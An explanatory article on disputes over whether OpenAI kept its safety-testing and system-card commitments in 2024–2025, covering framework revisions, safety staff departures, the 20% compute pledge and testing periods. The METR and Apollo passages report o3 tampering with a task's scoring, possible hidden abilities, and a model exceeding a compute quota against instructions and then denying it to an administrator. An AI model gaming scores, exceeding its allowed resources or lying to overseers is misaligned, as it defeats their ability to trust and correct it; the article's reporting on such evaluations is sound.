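# Disputes over whether OpenAI kept its safety testing and system card commitments, 2024–2025

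## What OpenAI promised, and how the company and its critics read the promises

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, has published promises about how it will test its AI models for danger and what it will tell the public about the results. In 2024 and 2025, former employees, outside testers, US senators and independent analysts accused it of not keeping them. They objected to the departure and reassignment of safety staff, shorter testing before release, and safety reports that they considered inaccurate or that were never published. OpenAI made these promises voluntarily, so the dispute depends on exactly what it wrote and when.

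Critics make three different complaints. Some say OpenAI broke a written commitment. Others say it kept to the wording but ignored the purpose. Still others think a practice was reckless even though no promise covered it. Telling these complaints apart requires reading the commitments themselves, which are set out in two pledges to governments and two versions of OpenAI's own framework.

In these disputes, an evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A system card is the report OpenAI publishes with a model, describing its safety tests and their results. A third-party tester is an outside organisation, such as METR or Apollo Research, that runs its own tests using access a company provides. A frontier model is at least as capable as the most capable models available, and the disputes are partly about who decides which models qualify.

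### The White House and Seoul pledges

In July 2023 the Biden administration convened seven companies to announce voluntary commitments. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, listed them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the sixth commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include the safety evaluations conducted, important limitations, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

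How much that promise covers depends on its last two words, "within scope". Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 given as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, OpenAI owes a report on every significant model stronger than GPT-4. If the frontier moves with the market, OpenAI owes one only when it releases a model stronger than everything already out, and a cheaper or smaller model that falls short of that needs no report, however capable it is. The list of 2023 models favours the fixed date, but the text does not settle the point.

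OpenAI republished the text on its own site. In OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, Anna Makanju, the company's vice-president for global affairs, described the commitments as "specific and concrete practices". System cards became the company's usual way of reporting. TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had called them "a key part" of its approach to accountability before the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit.

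OpenAI was also among the sixteen organisations that signed up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to be publicly transparent about how they did this. The commitments define frontier AI more broadly than the White House did, including models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Signatories may change their approach over time if they say so publicly and explain why.

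### The beta framework of December 2023

By then, OpenAI had written its own rules. The beta version of its Preparedness Framework, dated 18 December 2023, described how the company would test for catastrophic risks and when it would hold a model back (OpenAI, 2023).

OpenAI would track four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself or do AI research on its own. It would grade each model low, medium, high or critical in each category. A model is graded medium if it gives meaningfully better help to existing weapons experts, and high if it enables somebody who has taken an introductory biology course to create a biological threat. For persuasion, medium means content about as convincing as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper, while a critical model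 could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI called its thresholds "speculative" and expected to refine them.

Staff would then run the same evaluations on a pre-mitigation version of the model, which lacks safeguards such as training to refuse dangerous requests, and a post-mitigation version, which has them. OpenAI promised that the pre-mitigation tests would cover both the base model and "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector". Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrow set of data. A model that seems mediocre at virology may do much better after extra training in it, and a determined attacker might supply that training, so testers who skip fine-tuning can underestimate the danger.

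OpenAI said it would repeat the tests before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in ability. One trigger was a more than twofold increase in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods. Tests during training would use checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through training and may differ from the version customers eventually get. OpenAI set no minimum number of days for the testing, in the beta or later.

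The results go into a scorecard, a table of the risk level in each category before and after safeguards. OpenAI may deploy only models that score medium or below after safeguards, and may continue developing only those that score high or below. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI is only "aiming" to keep risk at medium. The scorecard is one of the three sections of the published framework, which is a good reason to think OpenAI meant it to be public, but the company did not commit to issuing a new one with each model. System cards appear only in a list of safety processes that OpenAI already had, so it is hard to identify a sentence in the beta framework that a missing system card would violate.

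Under the framework's governance section, a Preparedness team runs the tests and reports monthly. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides with or without the group's participation, and the board of directors can reverse the decision. Changes to the framework follow the same process. The language on outside scrutiny is firmer. Scorecard evaluations "will be audited by qualified, independent third-parties" as often as the Safety Advisory Group specifies, or as leadership or the board requests.

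Outsiders took the testing promises literally from the start. Zach Stein-Perlman, in his December 2023 analysis *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, summarised the scheme as testing fine-tuned models for dangerous capabilities, before and after mitigation, at least once every doubling of effective compute. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that he was "very happy" the framework existed, but warned that it depended on OpenAI honouring its spirit.

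### Version 2, April 2025

OpenAI replaced the beta on 15 April 2025. The table sets the main provisions side by side.

| | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked categories | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High and Critical |
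| Condition for release | Medium or below after safeguards | At High, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Timing of tests | Before, during and after training, including at any more than twofold rise in effective compute | Automated tests before each covered release; deeper studies if the Safety Advisory Group wants them |
| Fine-tuned test versions | For each kind of misuse | Depends on expected access, for example if OpenAI will release the weights |
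| Outside checks | Independent audits of scorecard evaluations | Outside testing if OpenAI deems it warranted, and when available and feasible |
| Publication | Scorecard, regularly updated | Results for "major deployments" |
| If a rival releases a dangerous model | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, on conditions |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classifies a capability as High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and as Critical if it opens an unprecedented new route to such harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development.

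The release rule changed less than news coverage suggested. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported for Fortune that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, where before it had stopped at medium. But the medium limit had always applied to the score after safeguards, so both versions allowed the release of a model with a dangerous underlying ability if the safeguards worked. Mowshowitz makes this point in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, where he calls the new text "a rather large retreat on the commitments" but finds the treatment of High risk functionally much the same. The beta required OpenAI to show that the safeguards worked by rerunning the evaluations on the safeguarded model and getting a medium score, whereas version 2 has the Safety Advisory Group judge whether the safeguards suffice and requires no particular score.

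OpenAI said it replaced the old method because it was "flawed", and even Stein-Perlman, a severe critic, agrees that it was. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), he points out that safeguards usually hold when a tester simply asks a dangerous question, which shows little about whether they would stop users who work to get around them. He objects that the replacement never specifies how much assurance is enough.

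OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, arguing that persuasion risks do not fit the definition of severe harm and often need a response from society at large. It now handles them through its usage policies, its published rules for model behaviour and its investigations of misuse. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that the downgrade was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. A safety researcher at another organisation, speaking anonymously, thought it reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to measure before release. Stein-Perlman also agreed with the removal, while Mowshowitz objected that people under the influence of a highly persuasive system might not want to stop it.

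OpenAI was releasing improved models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and wanted automated tests that could keep pace. "Deep dives", such as expert testing or laboratory studies, would check that the automated tests measured the right thing. The Safety Advisory Group can clear a model on the automated results alone.

Version 2 narrowed the fine-tuning promise, and OpenAI did not draw attention to the change. Testers now use a model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the best available supporting software, and tailor the effort to the access an attacker would have. Its example is "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can retrain it. The text therefore does not clearly require fine-tuned tests for a model that customers reach only through OpenAI's servers.

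Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had praised the original promise. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, he wrote that only OpenAI had committed to this strongest form of testing, though he found limited evidence that it was following through. When version 2 appeared, he wrote on X that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments", as Goldman and Kahn reported, and added that he was glad overall to see an update that "wasn't strictly required". The word "quietly" is fair, because OpenAI's twelve-entry change log covers how the company will elicit a model's full abilities but leaves out the narrower fine-tuning promise, the loss of the twofold-compute trigger and the end of the unconditional audit promise. Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on the change log.

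The competitor clause drew the angriest reactions. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions constrain OpenAI on paper, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic, told Goldman and Kahn that the company was signalling that nothing it said about safety was "carved in stone". Stein-Perlman welcomed the clause, reasoning that it is better for a company to admit publicly that it is lowering its standards than to lower them silently.

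The framework and its announcement word OpenAI's commitment to publish differently. The framework commits OpenAI to publishing results for "major deployments", including the scope of testing and the reasoning behind the decision to release. The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), commits it to publishing findings "with each frontier model release". Neither document defines "major" or "frontier", and when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides. The missing definitions mattered that same week, when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

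### Does version 2 guarantee anything?

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) analyzed version 2 of the framework clause by clause. They used a method from the study of designed objects, which distinguishes what an object demands of its users from what it requests, encourages or allows. They also compared the risks the framework tracks with a catalogue of 24 risk types. By their reading, the framework requests evaluation of a small minority of risks and demands evaluation of none, encourages the release of models with "medium" capabilities, and allows the chief executive to override every safety recommendation.

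The paper's finding about demands is less damning than it sounds, because it defines a demand as something nobody can work around, and no voluntary policy could meet that definition. The paper itself describes the framework as materially "nothing more than a PDF file". The beta version also expressly permitted the release of models with medium capabilities, so that point is not new to version 2. The paper's claim that the chief executive co-leads the board's safety committee, which would weaken the committee as a check, relies on an announcement from May 2024, more than a year before the paper was written.

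Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice or proceed without it. The board may reverse the decision but doesn't have to. The beta version gave leadership the same power, so a chief executive who overruled the group would not, by that act alone, have broken either version.

### Three ways of reading the promises

Public promises mattered to the critics because they had little else to hold OpenAI to. Adler told TechCrunch that no law mandated safety reports and that system cards were the industry's "main tool for transparency". If OpenAI drops such a promise without saying so, outsiders have no way to hold it to account. Stein-Perlman goes further and says OpenAI simply ignored its beta commitments on audits and fine-tuned testing, though he gives little documentation for this. He calls the new wording on outside testing "weaker but more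 honest". Confusion inside the company may have been part of the trouble. In Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a former employee said, "I could never really tell what we had promised".

OpenAI calls the framework "a living document", a phrase it used in both versions, and says its methods improved as it learned. Asked about a Financial Times report that it had cut testing time from months to days, a spokesperson told Obsolete that its safety practices "continue to be really rigorous". The Seoul text supports OpenAI's right to revise the framework if it explains the changes publicly, which it did for most but not all of them. But a revision cannot excuse earlier conduct, and the beta, with its provisions for fine-tuned tests and audits, was in force until 15 April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face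 breach*, reported that another rewrite was under way in August 2026.

Some safety researchers think both sides focus too much on the days before a launch. The tester METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a model can cause harm before release if it is stolen or used internally, and that earlier testing, internal monitoring and openness deserve more emphasis. Stein-Perlman would rather OpenAI left a wide safety margin below its thresholds than rushed every test to meet a release date.

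## Madry's reassignment and the safety staff who left

Between May 2024 and April 2025, most of the people who had led OpenAI's safety work left the company or moved to other jobs. These changes did not in themselves break a commitment, because the beta framework provided for a Preparedness team and a Safety Advisory Group without naming anyone to run them. Critics nonetheless took them as a sign that OpenAI was abandoning its promises. Turnover would affect those promises if the work stopped or outsiders could no longer tell who was responsible for it.

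### July 2024

Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor on leave, set up the Preparedness team in 2023. In mid-July 2024, OpenAI told its staff that he was moving to research on reasoning. The Information first reported the move, and later accounts agree that it happened but differ on what it meant.

OpenAI told employees that Madry would have a "bigger role within the research organization". A person who saw the announcement told The Information that the new job did not look nearly as prominent as the old one. In *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry to role focused on AI reasoning*, a CNBC story carried by NBC Connecticut, sources confirmed that OpenAI had "removed" him, while the company said he would still do core safety work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that Madry was working on a new and very important research project. Kaur and Biswas of Reuters reported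 Altman's explanation that two executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, were taking over the team "as part of unifying our safety work". The Information had reported that a researcher, Tejal Patwardhan, would manage much of the team's work. These two accounts are compatible if the executives were responsible for the team and Patwardhan ran it day to day.

None of these accounts includes Madry's own view. A former senior employee later told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". If so, a successor with the same title could still have had much less influence, but the claim is one anonymous person's judgement.

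According to CNBC, OpenAI reassigned Madry less than a week before five senators wrote to Altman about safety. The reassignment was therefore not a response to their letter.

### Why people left

The departures had begun in the spring. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which it had created ten months earlier to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just resigned. Leike said he had disagreed with the leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time", that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever had voted to fire Altman the previous November, but he wrote that he was "confident" OpenAI would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people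 can), as Fortune (2024) reported. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its research teams and had begun doing so weeks earlier.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, quit OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted its leaders to handle AGI responsibly. That August he gave the best-known estimate of the losses, saying that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety at the company and about 16 were left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Those who left included John Schulman, a co-founder who went to OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

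Kokotajlo's estimate covered only people who worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI, not everyone who worked on the safety of existing products. He said the exits were not coordinated, "just people sort of individually giving up", and that he could not speak for everyone who left. He also said that some of the remaining Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate.

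Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, left in October 2024. He wanted to be independent and influence AI from outside the industry, and he cited growing constraints on publishing, according to McKay's *Senior OpenAI Policy Leader Miles Brundage Departs the Company After Six Years*. OpenAI dissolved his team and moved its work to other departments. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI "nor any other frontier lab" was ready for AGI. Weng left in November and later joined a start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief.

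Steven Adler, who left at the end of 2024 after four years, also raised concerns that extended beyond OpenAI. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reported a post in which he called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble" and said that even a lab that wanted to act responsibly would face rivals willing to cut corners. He made more specific complaints about OpenAI's testing later.

Leike and Kokotajlo left in protest at OpenAI's leadership, while Brundage and Adler gave broader reasons. Public statements may understate the discontent, because until May 2024 OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, if they criticised the company. Altman said that he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never used it. The company then dropped the standard clause and released most former employees from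 it.

### The 20% pledge

Leike's complaint about computing power concerned the only staffing promise that included a number. In *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to work on superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting AI much smarter than humans to do what humans intend.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never got close to that share. They said the team received much less through the quarterly budget, and leadership routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Five said the problem grew worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, while another said it had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. In April 2026, the New Yorker put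 the team's share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

OpenAI eventually told the senators, in July 2024, that it had meant the pledge from the start to cover safety work throughout the company and not only the Superalignment team's. The original announcement partly supports this. Its opening lines mention the new team and the 20% together, so many readers understandably assumed that the compute was for the team. But the fuller wording further down dedicates the compute to the problem, calls the team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" and says OpenAI expects "many teams to contribute".

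The reply also changed the purpose of the compute. OpenAI had pledged it to superintelligence alignment, and had described safety work on current models such as ChatGPT as a separate, existing effort in the same announcement. By July 2024 the purpose had become "AI safety" in general. If OpenAI counts routine safety work on its products toward the 20%, the commitment is easier to meet than the original pledge.

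A breach is hard to prove because OpenAI set no interim deadlines for providing the compute. On the most literal reading, if it had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, it owed the team 20 units by July 2027. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. OpenAI was already far behind when it disbanded the team if the promise was 20% each year, but it was not yet late if most of the compute could come at the end. The 20% also applied only to compute secured by July 2023, so if OpenAI's total had since grown tenfold to 1,000 units, the 20 units would be only 2% of it.

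Even at a steady 5% of the July 2023 total per year, the team would have received only about 4% in its ten months. If the New Yorker's figure is a share of that same total, the team got less than half of that amount. Other teams' work could make up the difference, but outsiders can't check without knowing how much compute OpenAI had secured in 2023 and which projects it counts. OpenAI refused chips to the team it had called its main bet and then disbanded it, which is good evidence that the company neglected the purpose of the pledge. This does not prove that OpenAI violated the pledge as written, because the company has until July 2027 to fulfill it.

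*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported OpenAI's August 2026 statement that new safety monitoring had added about 20% to its compute use. The figure is similar to the one in the 2023 pledge but has no bearing on it, since it measures the overhead of monitoring models and OpenAI did not present it as counting toward the pledge.

### The senators' questions

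On 22 July 2024, U.S. Senators Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King sent Altman a letter with twelve questions and requested answers by 13 August. They first asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to safety research, what steps it was taking to do so, and, if it would not, what the real percentage was. They also asked about agreements that stop former staff from criticising the company, outside testing before release, early government access to the next model, and documentation of how OpenAI would meet its White House commitments. They did not ask about Madry or who was running the Preparedness team.

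The senators had left the words "secured to date" out of their summary of the compute pledge, which made it sound much larger than it was. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, restored the limit in his reply of 31 July, writing of resources "we had secured", but he replaced "four years" with "a multi-year period". He said OpenAI was upholding the commitment but did not say how much it had spent. Altman then posted that OpenAI was committed to allocating "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety across the company, again without the limit. NDTV reported the promise as 20% of OpenAI's computing resources, so the exchange left the public with a more generous version of the pledge than OpenAI had written.

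Kwon was more forthcoming on employment. He said OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual, and described an anonymous hotline for staff concerns that had opened in March. The senators had also asked whether OpenAI would give up other ways of penalising critics, such as barring them from share sales the company arranged. Kwon answered that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, but this did not address share sales, since a former employee can keep shares and still be unable to sell them.

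Senator Chuck Grassley also wrote to OpenAI on 1 August 2024 about the non-disclosure agreements. In a letter of 8 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked how many reports the hotline had received, and whether the employee handbook or the employment contract prevailed if the two conflicted. They also requested a list of every product that had bypassed safety review, and asked whether the US AI Safety Institute, which was negotiating early access to OpenAI's next model, would have any power to delay a release.

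### Who has run the work since

Candela held the Preparedness post for about eight months. In April 2025 he wrote on LinkedIn that three weeks earlier he had become an "intern" on a team applying AI to healthcare. He explained that he had been a manager since 2009 and wanted to get back to building things. Nothing in his explanation suggests that he moved in protest, and OpenAI told Obsolete that he had been closely involved in preparing the new version of the framework. But the company had not announced that its head of catastrophic risk had changed jobs.

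When Obsolete asked who was in charge, a spokesperson said OpenAI had brought all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years, had led the group for two months and was deciding which safeguards models needed. The group's leadership would rotate in one-year terms. OpenAI had spread the testing and other preparedness work across several teams.

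This is reasonable evidence that the work continued, though it comes only from the company. On the day version 2 came out, the spokesperson described the reorganisation as already complete. The beta had assigned the testing to a Preparedness team, so OpenAI may have departed from it for a few weeks before replacing it. That would be a minor breach unless tests or monthly reports also lapsed, and no public evidence shows that they did.

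Outsiders had more reason to complain about how little they could see. Version 2 does not name the advisory group's members, and Obsolete described the document as introducing the group, although the group had existed on paper since 2023. Some insiders were no better informed. The former employee who could never tell what OpenAI had promised also could not tell "if we had done it, or who was working on it", and called safety procedures "very siloed". By April 2025, Madry, Weng and Schulman had moved or left, so only two of the five staff members originally on the board's Safety and Security Committee were still in the same or similar roles.

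OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025. Fortune (2025) named Madry as the previous holder and did not mention Candela in that role. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for the job in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

That arrangement lasted about six months. Johannes Heidecke, who had succeeded Weng as head of safety systems in 2024, left in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice-president of research and safety, and made Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff on existing teams. Scandinaro moved to studying self-improving AI.

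OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. It had not previously said that this work reported to Jain. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the Financial Times had described much the same arrangement, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether it still counts as a team. The three areas match the categories that version 2 tracks, so each category has someone in charge.

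## How long and how thoroughly models were tested before release

OpenAI never promised a minimum number of days for safety testing, so a short test period breaks its framework only if the company skipped a test it had promised. Most of the public argument has still been about the length of testing. It began with GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, which was OpenAI's first major opportunity to apply the beta framework.

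### GPT-4o's single week

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's catastrophic-risk tests into one week to meet a launch date set by its leaders. Three people familiar with the matter described the pressure. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." Employees expected the model to pass, but many were dismayed that the company was treating its new testing protocol as an afterthought.

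A member of the Preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed that the team had only a week for testing. In April he had seen that time would be tight and agreed a fallback with OpenAI's leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held rehearsals, lined up human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. He thought a week was enough to complete the tests, but said it was "just not the best way to do it". Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and would allow more time in future.

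The two accounts are closer than the quotations make them seem. Nobody said that OpenAI had skipped a test the beta framework required, and the fallback meant that a bad result could still have changed what the company released. The review probably suffered more than the testing, because the Safety Advisory Group had to weigh the evidence in a hurry. Critics can therefore fairly complain that OpenAI fell short of the framework's purpose, but they have a weak case that it violated the wording. Held's assurance of more time, which gave no figure, is the closest OpenAI came to a promise about duration.

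### What the court cases add

Families of ChatGPT users have since made stronger claims in court. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, allege that Sam Altman moved up the GPT-4o deadline to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible", as the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. They also allege that he personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to attack the model and look for weaknesses, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*. Complaints filed in November 2025 allege that Altman learned Google would unveil its Gemini model on 14 May 2024 and ordered GPT-4o released the day before, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI compressed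 "months of safety testing into a single week".

These are allegations, and they add little independent evidence. In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines plead everything outside their own experience "upon information and belief", which means they believe it but cannot vouch for it. The Carrier complaint repeats the launch-party quotation from the Washington Post. Its claim about months of testing goes further than the Post, which described a rushed week but did not report that the week had replaced a longer schedule.

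The rushed tests also covered different dangers from the ones in these lawsuits. The Preparedness team was testing for the risks that the beta tracked, which did not include self-harm, so running the same tests for longer might still have missed the problem. The Raines' complaint about method is more relevant. They say OpenAI designed GPT-4o for long conversations, yet its later report on GPT-5 suggests that it tested safety almost entirely with isolated prompts.

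Mira Murati and Helen Toner, a former director, gave sworn testimony in *Musk v. OpenAI*, Elon Musk's suit over the company's shift towards profit, which went to trial in spring 2026. Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reported that jurors watched a recorded deposition in which Murati accused Altman of misleading her over whether a new model had to go before the deployment safety board, OpenAI's internal panel for risky launches. Toner testified that there was no clear-cut way to test for safety and that the board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Murati's evidence bears on Altman's respect for internal review, but neither account establishes what happened in GPT-4o's test week, for which the best evidence is still what OpenAI's own people told the Post.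 The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported. The case was about OpenAI's charitable mission, so the verdict did not decide whether its testing was adequate.

### The Financial Times report

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups days for testing that once took months. Eight people familiar with the testing told the reporter, Cristina Criddle, that it had become less thorough, with too little time and too few resources, according to a transcript of her article in the blogger Bernie Goldbach's *Need Longer AI Testing Time*. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a model built for complex reasoning that OpenAI was preparing to release, and one of them called the haste "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster". Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, and one said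 that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months in.

OpenAI answered that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems at the time, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

OpenAI therefore accepted that testing took less time and denied only that it had got worse. OpenAI released GPT-4 before the beta framework existed and never promised six months of testing for later models, so the comparison with GPT-4 is less damaging than it looks. The change was also less recent than the article implied, since GPT-4o had been tested for only a week eleven months earlier. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) summarized the story as a fall from months to "just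 days", but only some o3 testers had less than a week.

The GPT-4 tester's remark about the second month is harder to answer, because automation speeds up known tests but helps much less when people must discover an ability that nobody thought to test for. That kind of discovery seems to be what took two months with GPT-4. The remark is one anonymous person's memory of one model, tested when the methods were new, so it doesn't establish how long testing should last. It does suggest that OpenAI's claims about efficiency addressed only part of the work.

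### METR's access

METR, an outside tester, criticised its access to o3 and the smaller o4-mini under its own name. Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying it did the evaluation "in a relatively short time" and with only "simple agent scaffolds". A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. A better scaffold can raise a model's score without changing the model, and METR expected higher scores with more effort.

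OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, published on 16 April 2025, says METR's work lasted 15 days. METR tested earlier checkpoints and received some of OpenAI's internal results. It estimated that o3 could complete tasks of about 90 minutes 50% of the time, which was above its projections. It also found o3 cheating in roughly 1% of attempts. In one exercise, o3 was supposed to make a piece of chip software run faster, but in 5 of 24 runs it tampered with the scoring instead.

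METR could not determine whether o3 was hiding abilities. It found no sign of this in the model's answers, but thought that detecting it reliably would probably require studying the model's internal reasoning. METR did not conclude that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk.

METR had faced a similar problem in September 2024, when it had about ten days to test o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model. The model did no better than the best public models on METR's tasks, but METR said it "could not confidently upper-bound" what the model could do. Small improvements to the scaffold had raised the scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. A company that wants to release a model needs evidence of what the model cannot do, and a low score after ten days may only mean that the testers had not yet worked out how to get the best from it.

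METR received a version of GPT-4.5 in February 2025, a week before the model's release. The table lists the testing periods that sources have given for each model.

| Model | Release | Who was testing | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Testers who spoke to the Financial Times | Six months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | OpenAI's Preparedness team | One week |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | About ten days |
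| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | One week |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | Some other testers | Under a week |

The rows include both internal and outside testing, so they do not form a single trend. METR had more time with o3 than with o1-preview, so its access did not shrink steadily. However, press coverage called the o3 work rushed compared with the testing of the full o1 model.

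METR was one of several outside testers for o3. The US and UK government institutes, Apollo Research and the cybersecurity firm Pattern Labs also had early access. Apollo saw a model raise a computing quota from 100 credits to 500 after being told not to change it, then deny to an administrator that it had done so. Short tests can therefore find troubling behaviour, but how much they miss is unknown. OpenAI described its own results as a lower bound on what the models could do.

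### The missing fine-tuned tests

In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI committed to testing versions of a model fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse, so critics can check the charge about fine-tuning against that document.

OpenAI often trains a "helpful-only" version of a model, which answers any request, however dangerous. This shows what the model can already do when it doesn't refuse. Task-specific training goes further by adding knowledge of a dangerous subject, such as virology. The Financial Times' sources said this further training was expensive because it required outside experts, new datasets, engineers and computing power.

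In a comment on *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo recalled warning in 2022 that dangerous-capability tests would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of them. Another commenter pointed out that the most capable version of a model doesn't yet exist on the day of release, because outsiders keep improving the scaffolds. This limits what any test before release can show, but it is a poor reason for OpenAI to leave out a method it has already committed to.

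Adler had based his doubts in that article on OpenAI's public reports. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had fine-tuned only an older, less capable model, and had never published how newer models such as o1 and o3-mini would score if fine-tuned the same way. "If it is not following through on this commitment, the public deserves to know," Adler told the newspaper.

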